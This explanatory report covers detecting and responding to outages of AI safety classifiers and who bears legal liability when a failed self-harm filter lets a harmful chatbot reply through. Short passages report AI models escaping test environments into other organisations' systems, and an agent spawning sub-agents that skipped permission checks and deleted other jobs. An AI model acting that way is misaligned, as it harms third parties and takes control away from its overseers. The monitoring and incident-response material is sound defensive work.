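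Anthropic found another failure only because its competitor OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic then searched its old transcripts and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Internet access had mistakenly been left open in a test environment run by another company. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked which period and models the 141,006 test runs in the search covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that it had found every incident.

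The Next Web found that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards, so these disclosures don't show that Anthropic is worse than they are at noticing outages.

### Catching a silent failure

In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes, but that access had been open for several weeks. A company in that position would gain much more from detecting problems sooner than from responding faster.

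The easiest way to detect an outage is to compare the number of requests served with the number of verdicts recorded. If a million requests reached the model yesterday and the classifier recorded 940,000 verdicts, 60,000 requests went unchecked. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, this comparison would have shown about 400,000 exchanges a day and no verdicts.

The system has to record harmless verdicts as well as harmful ones, or a classifier that has stopped working will look the same as one that has found nothing harmful. Requests and verdicts should be counted on different machines, so that one setting can't stop both counts. Software should also match verdicts to requests by request number, because the totals can agree even when some requests have no verdict. This happens if 1,000 requests have no verdict and another 1,000 have two each because of retries.

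Counting verdicts doesn't catch a classifier that receives blank text and labels it harmless, since every request still gets a verdict. A deployer can catch this by regularly sending a test prompt that the check should block. At a million requests a day, about 700 arrive each minute, so with a test every minute, at most about 700 requests get through before the failure is detected. The average is half that because failures start, on average, midway between tests, which is also why the formula for a plant's valves divides the time between tests by two. If the alarm waits for a second failed test, to avoid waking someone over one lost connection, the maximum doubles to about 1,400.

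Those limits apply only to the route tested. Testing ten routes every minute takes 14,400 prompts a day, which adds 1.4 per cent to the traffic. Each test has to follow the same path as a customer's message. If testers use a staff account and the software treats staff requests differently, every test could pass while customers' messages go unchecked. A deployer that reuses stored verdicts should also vary the wording of the test prompt, or a stored verdict could block it after the classifier has crashed.

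The last method is an alarm for a falling block rate. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 1 message in 1,000, which at this volume is 1,000 a day, or about 7 every ten minutes. If blocks arrive at random and at a steady rate, a gap of more than ten minutes will happen by chance about once a day, and a gap of more than 20 minutes about once in three years, so an alarm set to 20 minutes will rarely be false. Real traffic varies during the day, so the deployer would need a longer threshold at night. The method is much less useful for a small shop whose classifier blocks one message a day, because a day without a block is normal.

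The deployer should measure the block rate separately for each route. If a route that carries 5 per cent of the traffic loses its classifier, total blocks fall from about 1,000 a day to 950, which is within normal variation. A separate alarm for each route wouldn't have detected Anthropic's gap, because the classifiers had never run on the feedback platforms and so the block rate there had never fallen.

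| Failure | Comparing requests with verdicts | A test prompt every minute | Alarm on block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier crashes and the system fails open | Catches it at the next comparison | Catches it within a minute | Catches it in about 20 minutes |
| Nobody ever connected the classifier to a route | Catches it, if the count includes the route | Catches it, if someone tests the route | Misses it |
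| The classifier receives blank text | Misses it | Catches it within a minute | Catches it in about 20 minutes |
| The classifier works but its blocking is off | Misses it | Catches it within a minute | Catches it only if the alarm counts messages actually blocked |
| One check in five fails at random | Catches it at the next comparison | Has a 89 per cent chance of catching it within ten minutes | Probably catches it within a day |

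A deployer with little money should start with test prompts, because they also show whether the system blocks anything. It should add the count to find routes that nobody thought to test. With either method, the alarm should call a person who has to respond, not send an email like those that Knight Capital's staff ignored.

### What a supplier's notice leaves open

A deployer that rents its classifier may first hear of an outage from the supplier's status page. Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps, for example, screens messages to customers' AI applications. At 16:31 UTC on 27 October, Cloudflare reported "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection" in a notice titled *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026). Three minutes later, it said it had identified the problem and was working on a fix.

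Those two entries told a deployer which check to worry about and roughly when to start looking in its own logs. To decide what to do next, a deployer would also need to know:

- whether prompts passed or the system blocked them when detection failed
- when the failures began, since 16:31 may only be when Cloudflare opened the notice
- what share of prompts the failures affected, and on which routes
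- how to recognise an affected request in the logs
- whether the supplier's other checks were working

A more useful notice, with invented details, might read: "Since 16:12 UTC, about one prompt in five has passed without a topic check. Affected requests have no topic score. Other checks are working. The next update will be at 17:00." A supplier probably won't know all this within three minutes, but a quick, vague warning is better than a precise one an hour later. The deployer can send its own test prompts to check whether harmful messages are passing. If the fault is intermittent, one blocked test proves little, so the deployer should send 20 or more at once.

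### Who decides, and when to stop

A team should decide before an outage who may change what the system does, because a fault can happen while the managers are asleep. For most services, one on-call engineer should be able to make a route fail closed without asking anyone. If that is a mistake, customers will complain within minutes and the engineer can reverse it.

Turning off a check or making it fail open should require a second person, a written reason and an expiry time. If the flag at Anthropic had expired after 24 hours, the gap would have ended after about 400,000 exchanges unless someone had renewed it. The switch should never also turn off logging. On a service for people in crisis, the engineer should be able to switch only to a prewritten message with a helpline number, not to an error page.

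Software can often act before a person does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built for its test environments after the July incidents. If a model tries to escape, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

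The break-even rule determines what each route does in the first minutes. Staff should reconsider that decision if the facts behind it change, for example if the outage becomes public, traffic rises strangely or a second check fails. A fail-open route should also have a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, after which it closes unless someone decides to keep it open, because a longer outage gives attackers more time to notice it. If nobody can tell whether a check is working, staff should treat it as down.

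### What to save and whom to tell

Engineers naturally want to restart a broken server at once, but a restart can erase the evidence of what went wrong. If the route is already closed, they can afford five minutes to save:

- the settings and software versions in use, and any recent changes
- the classifier's logs, including errors and missing verdicts
- the messages and replies from the affected period, with their request numbers
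- the alarms, and a timed record of what staff did about them

Someone also has to suspend automatic deletion. If a system deletes transcripts after 30 days and staff find a fault that began 29 days earlier, they lose another day of evidence for each day they wait.

Staff should first tell the people who can still prevent harm, including the supplier, which may not know that its classifier is down, and any employees who can stop a refund or delivery. They should then warn customers who received a dangerous answer. A developer should tell its deployers what failed and how to find the affected requests, even if its contract doesn't require prompt notice. Staff should also tell lawyers and insurers early, because some reporting deadlines are short, but they shouldn't delay a warning about a dangerous dose until a lawyer has approved every word.

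### Screening what got through

Once the classifier works again, staff can run it on the messages and replies that passed unchecked. In the earlier example, 30,000 requests went through and about 3 were harmful. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would flag about 303. Staff could read those in about two and a half hours, while reading all 30,000 would take 250 hours. They should start with anything that led to an action they can still reverse, then read the replies that could cause injury soonest.

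Checking only a sample is a poor substitute for checking everything. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's routine monitoring covers only 0.2 per cent of some internal traffic. If it had screened the feedback platforms at that rate, it would have expected to find about 2 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts and probably none of the 62 that staff read in full.

A full search can still miss harmful conversations. If the classifier gave wrong verdicts during the outage, running the same version again will repeat them, so staff should use a corrected version or a different model. They can estimate how many harmful conversations the search misses by hiding known examples among the rest. If it finds 15 of 20 hidden examples, it has probably missed about a quarter of the other harmful conversations too.

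Staff should also group conversations by account, because an attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic gives this reason for keeping more data on its most capable models. Grouping would also help with the feedback platforms, where one person could have spread a project over hundreds of short chats.

### When to restore the service

A classifier may start answering again before it is fixed. Before restoring normal service, staff should know what caused the fault and confirm that test prompts are blocked on every route and that every request gets a verdict. Intermittent faults take more testing because a few successful tests provide almost no evidence of a fix. If one check in 100 still fails, all 300 tests in a run will pass about one time in 20.

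Restoring the service in stages limits the damage if the repair hasn't worked. Staff can send 5 per cent of traffic through the repaired check for half an hour, then the rest. Anthropic did something similar after the July incidents, when it paused some of its riskier model training environments. It resumed most of this training within weeks but kept some high-risk environments closed until someone could review them by hand.

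Reviewers' mistakes can also undermine a careful restart. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It reinstated each one only after a fix, but later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A team can reduce this risk by requiring a second reviewer before anyone dismisses an alarm about a safety control.

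As part of the repair, engineers should also look for the same fault elsewhere. If a flag turned off one classifier, they should list every other control the flag affects and every route whose requests carry it.

In this example, the pharmacy's assistant answers 14 questions a minute when a faulty update breaks its output check:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The output check stops working, and the assistant fails open. |
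| 14:02 | A second test prompt gets through, and an alarm calls the engineer on call. |
| 14:06 | The engineer replaces generated answers with a pharmacist's phone number. About 84 unchecked replies have gone out. |
| 14:10 | A colleague saves the settings and logs, suspends deletion and calls the supplier. |
| 14:40 | A pharmacist finishes reading the 84 replies and finds two dangerous doses. She phones one customer, who was logged in. |
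| 15:10 | The supplier reverses the update. The pharmacy sends 300 test prompts down each route, and the check blocks them all. |
| 15:30 | The engineer restores generated answers for 5 per cent of customers. |
| 16:00 | The engineer restores them for everyone. |

The second customer wasn't logged in, so the pharmacy can't phone her. It can only post a correction that she will see if she reopens the chat. A service that gives advice about medicines could reduce this problem by asking for a phone number before answering questions about doses.

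### Traffic that nobody kept

Staff can't screen traffic that the company never recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm it.

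Customers often have good reasons to avoid leaving records. A hospital may not want a supplier to keep patients' questions, and stored conversations can leak. Anthropic has agreed to keep no data for some customers, but it is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Those records help only with outages that staff find soon. If Anthropic had deleted the feedback transcripts after 30 days, it could have reviewed only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges.

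Saving text only when a check fails is a compromise that works for timeouts, which the software detects, but not for silent failures, because the software treats those messages as checked and deletes their text. Even from logs without text, the operator can tell how many messages went unchecked and which customers to warn, though not what anyone read. Once warned, a hospital that keeps its own transcripts can screen the affected ones on its own computers.

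If nobody keeps the text, the deployer has a stronger reason to fail closed. Screening saved text later sometimes lets staff warn a person in time to reduce the harm from an unchecked reply. Without that screening, the average harm in the break-even rule is higher, and frequent test prompts are the main way to limit how many people an outage affects.

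## Who pays when an outage lets someone come to harm

Even a short outage can lead to an injury and a lawsuit. Suppose a deployer runs an app where people chat with a bot about their day. A developer supplies the model and a classifier that checks for signs of self-harm. When the classifier finds them, the app withholds the model's reply and shows a crisis line's number instead. One night a user, Nora, writes that she is thinking of hurting herself. The classifier doesn't respond within two seconds, so the deployer's code shows her the model's reply without the check. The reply encourages her, and she injures herself but survives. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to $600,000, and a jury would value her pain and suffering at $400,000.

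No court appears to have ruled on an AI filter outage. Nora's lawyers would have to base her claim on the general law on negligence and defective products, and on older cases about alarms and power cuts.

### Whether anyone owed her a duty

To win a negligence claim in the US, Nora has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people, even those they have no contract with.

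Self-harm complicates this because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, and have placed a duty to prevent it mainly on those with custody of the person, such as hospitals and jails. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's supreme court held that church counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. The deployer would cite that case. Nora's lawyers would answer that the counsellors were accused of failing to help, whereas the chatbot's reply made things worse.

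They would also cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbot characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted that the company never had custody of him, but she let the negligence claim proceed because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She was applying Florida law, so a California court wouldn't have to agree.

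Defendants in other chatbot cases deny that they could foresee the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans. Nora's deployer would struggle to make that argument, since it had installed a classifier to look for messages like hers. Leaving out the classifier wouldn't necessarily have protected the deployer, because a company can also face a claim for having no safety check.

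### Whether failing open was careless

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) times the loss it would cause (*L*):

```
careless if   B  <  P × L
```

The service in the break-even example handles 30,000 requests a month while its check is down. Failing closed would cost $1,500 a month and stop 2.4 harmful passes a month. If 1 in 500 of those passes leads to a $1 million injury like Nora's and the rest do no damage, the average harm per pass is $2,000. The expected harm is then $4,800 a month, more than three times the cost of preventing it, so failing open was careless.

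The test uses the average harm the deployer should have expected, but if Nora wins, she recovers her actual loss. At these rates, an injury like hers happens about once in 17 years. The deployer may truthfully testify that it has failed open for five years without hurting anyone, but five years without an injury would be the most likely record even if every number in the calculation were right.

The deployer's better answer is that some users need a reply. If refusing a harmless message costs $0.20 on average, because some users are lonely or frightened, failing closed costs $6,000 a month and failing open looks reasonable. But Nora's lawyers can propose showing the prewritten crisis-line message instead of an error page. If that costs $2,000 a month, including maintenance, it still costs much less than the expected harm.

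Juries rarely see the formula, and judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. Jurors may also resent a company that put a price on injuries. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, after evidence that Ford had known of the danger and of inexpensive fixes. A deployer that does the break-even calculation should therefore be ready to show that it acted on the result.

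The deployer may also point out that Microsoft, Google and others fail open by default. Courts consider common industry practice, but following it isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have heard the weather forecast in time to shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, and the sets on board, which belonged to the captains, were broken. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and available device.

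That case fits Nora's claim unusually well, since the tugs also had a safety device that wasn't working. But failing closed turns users away, while a working radio inconveniences nobody, so a court could accept the vendors' default for ordinary chat. That default would be harder to accept for a self-harm check, where a missed message can lead to a death.

### What the classifier would have caught

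Nora also has to prove that the outage made a difference. US courts normally ask whether she would more likely than not have avoided the injury if the defendant had taken care. A classifier that catches 80 per cent of messages like hers would probably have caught hers, but she loses if it catches only 40 per cent. The table assumes for now that catching the message would have prevented the injury.

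| | Classifier catches 80 per cent | Classifier catches 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from failing open, per month | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| Careless, if failing closed costs $1,500? | Yes | Yes |
| Would probably have caught Nora's message? | Yes | No |
| Damages under the usual rule | $1 million | Nothing |
| Damages in proportion to the chance | $800,000 | $400,000 |

With the weaker classifier, the deployer is careless every month but never has to pay, because each injured user can show only a 40 per cent chance that the classifier would have prevented the harm, and so loses. Some courts avoid this result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance. In 2008 the highest court in Massachusetts approved damages based on 37.5 per cent of the full loss for the family of a patient who had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival before a doctor's mistake. Britain's House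 of Lords rejected that approach in 2005 in *Gregg v Scott*, where the patient's chance had been 42 per cent. Few courts have compensated people for lost chances outside medicine, so Nora couldn't count on it.

She has two better options. She can argue that the deployer was careless in choosing the weaker classifier as well as in failing open. If a careful deployer would have had the 80 per cent classifier running, it would probably have caught her message. She can also run her actual message through the version of the classifier in use that night. If it flags the message, the average catch rate hardly matters. If it doesn't, the deployer has a strong defence. Either side may therefore need the saved message and software version, and if a company deletes them once it expects a lawsuit, the judge may tell the jury to assume they would have hurt its case.

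Catching the message might not have prevented the injury, either. Suppose 70 per cent of users who see the crisis line's number instead of an encouraging reply avoid injury. With the 80 per cent classifier, the chance that Nora would have avoided injury is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, and she wins. If only 60 per cent of users avoid injury, her chance falls to 48 per cent and she loses. Nobody can measure that rate so precisely, so this part of the case would depend on expert witnesses and on what Nora did in the minutes after she read the reply.

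### When an app counts as a product

In a product liability case, the court examines the design of what the company sold rather than the company's conduct. In many states, Nora would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented her injury. Here the alternative is to fail closed or to show the prewritten message. Either might take a small change to the code that handles a timeout.

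California law makes the injured person's case easier to prove. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A deployer that never estimated how many messages were harmful would have little evidence of that.

All this depends on the app being a "product". In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that the few court decisions on software mostly held that it wasn't one, except as part of a physical product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) said it was still unclear whether strict product liability would extend to language models, because courts have typically viewed software as a service.

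The judge in *Garcia* treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the decision as extending to chatbots an approach courts had already taken to social media design.

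On that approach, the code that carried on after a timeout is design, even though the words that encouraged Nora are expression. The deployer could object that a filter deals only with words, so her claim is really about what the chatbot wrote. The judge in *Garcia* rejected a similar objection, since the harmful conversations were allegedly possible only because of the design. An outage claim may be easier than most, because the deployer had already chosen to use a classifier to withhold such replies, so a court wouldn't need to decide what a chatbot should be allowed to write.

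The judge in *Garcia* also explained that the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially helped integrate it in a way that made the finished product defective. She allowed claims against Google to proceed because it had allegedly helped build its models into the app. A developer that only rents out a classifier and clearly documents what happens after a timeout would be in a stronger position than Google. But one that supplies a code library that fails open by default has contributed to the dangerous part of the design.

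The ruling has limits as a precedent. It rests on the mother's unproven allegations, and the judge did not make a final decision on whether a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, although Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group involved in the suit, still listed the case as active in February. A settlement would mean that no appeals court reviews the ruling.

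California courts have given only hints on the question. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a trial judge let a claim proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the Uber app was a product, though they would still have to prove it. Such rulings don't bind other courts.

### The cases against OpenAI

The largest group of claims that could settle the point is in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that Judge Stephen Murphy had agreed to coordinate twelve suits and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. San Francisco Superior Court's order is titled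 *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title is not a finding that ChatGPT is a product, and no ruling on that question from the coordinated cases appears to have been published.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over the death of Adam Raine, comes closest to Nora's product claim. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, his parents describe the lack of effective content safeguards as a design defect. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who survived, as Nora did. The man, who has bipolar disorder, blames a lack of safeguards for ChatGPT replies that allegedly encouraged him to attempt suicide.

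The number of cases is growing quickly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. In a separate federal case over a man who killed his mother, a judge refused OpenAI's request to wait for a related state case, Courthouse News reported. The ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

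Published accounts of these suits describe safeguards that were weak, missing or easy to get around, rather than a filter that had stopped working. But a user can't tell the difference from the reply. Nora might sue over missing safeguards and learn about the timeout only when the court orders the deployer to hand over its logs. One of these suits could therefore turn out to involve an outage. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable injury claims settle before judgment, so the outage could also stay hidden.

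### The new EU rules

Nora would have an easier claim in the European Union under Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. A chatbot already on the market by then stays under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies it, which might include replacing its model.

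The directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on the user's phone or in the cloud. The deployer counts as a manufacturer if it sells the app under its own name. A digital service that the app needs for one of its functions counts as a component, so the rented classifier is covered too. Nora has to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The injury may be physical or a medically recognised psychological harm.

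A defendant could still argue that information isn't a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Nora's lawyers would answer that the app, unlike a newspaper, had a filter that was supposed to catch the mistake, and that the filter is part of the software.

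A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so. A smoke alarm that doesn't sound in a fire is the obvious example, and a self-harm classifier that returns no result looks very similar.

One recital, an explanatory passage in the directive's preamble, comes close to describing an outage. Under it, manufacturers aren't responsible for faults in the internet connection, but a product that depends on the connection and doesn't stay safe when it is lost could be found defective. If a network fault between the app and the classifier caused the timeout, the deployer couldn't simply blame the network. The recital doesn't require the app to stop, so a prewritten message would be enough. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, and "could" leaves the decision to the court.

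The directive also helps with proof. If Nora presents a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. The court must then presume a defect if:

- the company doesn't disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm

The last of these may not help her, because a timeout that produces a normal-looking reply isn't obvious. But if technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once she shows it is likely.

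Under a separate presumption, a defect is taken to have caused the harm if the defect is established and the harm is of the kind it typically causes. Nora's claim against the deployer with the 40 per cent classifier could then succeed, since she would no longer need to start by showing that the classifier would probably have caught her message. The deployer could rebut the presumption by running the message through the old version of the classifier and showing that it was not caught.

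If the deployer and the developer are both liable, Nora can collect the whole amount from either. Neither can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to her, so a sentence about outages in the app's terms would not reduce what they owe her. The companies can still agree how to divide the cost between themselves. A company that uses a small software maker's component can also agree to waive its right to recover the money from that maker.

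The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost to a scam that a filter should have stopped. The EU had planned a second law on AI liability. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) describes it as a law that would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of damage. The EU withdrew the proposal, so claims for purely financial losses depend on each country's own law.

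### A fire alarm and a blackout

*Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) arose from a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper. The company monitoring the building's alarm received the signals but, after a mix-up over whether the system was in service, didn't pass them to the fire department. New York's highest court held that the company had a duty of care beyond its contract, partly because the public has a strong interest in fire protection. The court also refused to let the contract limit liability for gross negligence.

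The reasoning about public interest could apply to a self-harm classifier, because its failure can also lead to deaths and several states now regulate companion chatbots. It would apply poorly to a filter for rude words. In *Sommer*, the building's owner was the alarm company's customer, so the case is most useful to a deployer that wants to get past a developer's liability cap. The court also set a high standard for gross negligence, requiring conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing" or shows reckless indifference to other people's rights. A two-second timeout wouldn't meet that standard, but a developer's silence about a classifier it knew was down all weekend might.

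*Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) is more helpful to the developer. During the New York blackout of July 1977, a 77-year-old tenant went down to the basement for water, because his building's electric pump had stopped, and fell on the dark stairs. A jury in another case had found the electricity company, Con Edison, grossly negligent. The tenant bought electricity from Con Edison for his flat, but his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs. The court wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits, so it held that Con Edison owed him no duty on the stairs. A dissenting judge objected that Con Edison hadn't shown that paying such claims would ruin it.

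The developer would argue that it is in Con Edison's position, because Nora has a contract with the deployer but probably not with the developer. A classifier may also serve thousands of apps, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability that looks "enormous" or "indeterminate". The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a blackout affects everyone in the city at once, whereas the break-even example had 2.4 harmful passes a month among 30 million requests. Second, Con Edison only stopped supplying electricity, but if the developer's model wrote the reply that encouraged Nora, the developer supplied the thing that hurt her, and US product liability hasn't generally required a contract with the manufacturer for a long time.

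*Strauss* would fit better if the classifier came from a vendor that had nothing to do with the model. The vendor's service would have stopped, as the electricity did, and another company would have decided to keep operating without it.

### Who could prevent the harm more cheaply

Economists usually ask which liability rule gives each company the right incentive to prevent harm, and the answer depends on what the companies can see. De Chiara and colleagues model an expert, such as a doctor, who takes advice from an AI system and chooses between a safe action and a risky one that may injure a client. With probability ρ (rho), the advice rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + ρ) / 2. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but the expert can't see how much it has spent. The expert can pay to check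 the advice, though imperfectly. If the client is hurt, the expert's reputation suffers some damage.

If the expert is liable, she has the right incentives to check the advice and choose the action, because she bears the full cost of a mistake. But the developer then has no reason to invest, since nobody can see its investment and it never pays for an injury. Making the developer liable gets it to invest but distorts the expert's incentives. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when it is critical to get her to check, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to do without the check.

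They contrast this with a 2005 model by Hay and Spier, in which users can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety and can afford to pay for any harm. In that model, making only the users liable works perfectly, because they will pay more for a safer product. If users can't afford the damages, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

Nora's case differs from both models because no expert reads the chatbot's reply before it reaches her. The closest thing to a check is code that withholds the reply when the verdict is missing. An example with invented costs still shows why visibility matters. Over a year, failing open causes $57,600 of expected harm, while failing closed costs the deployer $18,000 in refusals. Suppose the developer could also cut outages by 90 per cent by spending $5,000 a year on better servers for this deployer.

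| Who pays for injuries | What the companies do | Yearly cost, including injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The deployer fails open | $57,600 |
| The deployer, which can't see how reliable the classifier is | The deployer fails closed | $18,000 |
| The developer | The developer improves its servers, and the deployer fails open | $10,760 |
| The deployer, which can see the reliability and pay for more | The deployer fails closed and pays for better servers | $6,800 |

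If the servers cost $20,000 instead, the developer would still buy them to avoid paying for injuries, and the total cost under developer liability would rise to $25,760. Deployer liability would then be cheaper whether or not the deployer knew how often the classifier fails. So neither rule is always better, but a deployer with that knowledge can get the best result in both cases. This is a practical argument for requiring developers to publish their filters' uptime.

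The example also assumes that every injured person sues and wins. If fewer than about 31 in 100 do, expected damages fall below $18,000, and the deployer saves money by failing open and paying the damages. Since many users will never learn that a filter was down, lawsuits alone probably give deployers too little reason to fail closed.

For most outages, it seems right for the deployer to pay first, because its code determines what happens after a timeout. If the deployer can't afford the full amount, Hay and Spier's result supports making the developer cover the rest. The developer should probably pay first if it hid the failure from the deployer, or if its filter runs inside its own cloud and sends out unchecked replies without marking them, which leaves the deployer with no verdict to look for and no decision to make.

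### How the defendants would divide the bill

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Both companies could still argue that the injury wasn't foreseeable, that the classifier would have missed Nora's message, or that somebody else was more to blame. The law would probably change little in an outage case, because the argument is about a timeout and the code that handled it, and few lawyers would claim that the chatbot bypassed its filter autonomously.

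Each company's obvious defence is still to blame the other, and this affects how much Nora receives. Suppose a California jury finds both companies negligent and puts 70 per cent of the fault on the deployer and 30 per cent on the developer. Each company is liable for all of her $600,000 in financial losses, but only for its own share of the $400,000 for pain and suffering. If the deployer is bankrupt, Nora can collect $720,000 from the developer (the $600,000 plus 30 per cent of the $400,000) and loses the other $280,000. Under the EU directive, she could collect the full $1 million from the developer if its component was defective. She might also recover the full amount in a California product claim, because courts there have held companies that supplied the same defective product jointly liable for all the damages.

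If both companies can pay, Nora might collect $880,000 from the deployer and $120,000 from the developer. The deployer could then claim $180,000 from the developer for the developer's 30 per cent share of the financial losses. But if the deployer pays the developer $5,000 a month under a contract that caps all such claims at twelve months' fees, the deployer would recover only $60,000. It would end up paying $820,000, although the jury put its share at $700,000.

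The contract may also make the deployer reimburse the developer for Nora's claim. California courts tend to read a general promise of that kind as excluding the developer's own active negligence unless the wording clearly covers it. The two companies could therefore end up in a second lawsuit over whether letting a classifier time out was active negligence.

A settlement can end that argument. In California, if a defendant settles with the injured person in good faith, the other defendants can't make it pay a share of the damages. If the developer settled early for $150,000 and a judge approved the settlement, the deployer couldn't seek a share from it, but the payment would reduce what Nora could collect from the deployer. The developer has good reason to settle first, particularly if its logs show that the classifier had been timing out for weeks.
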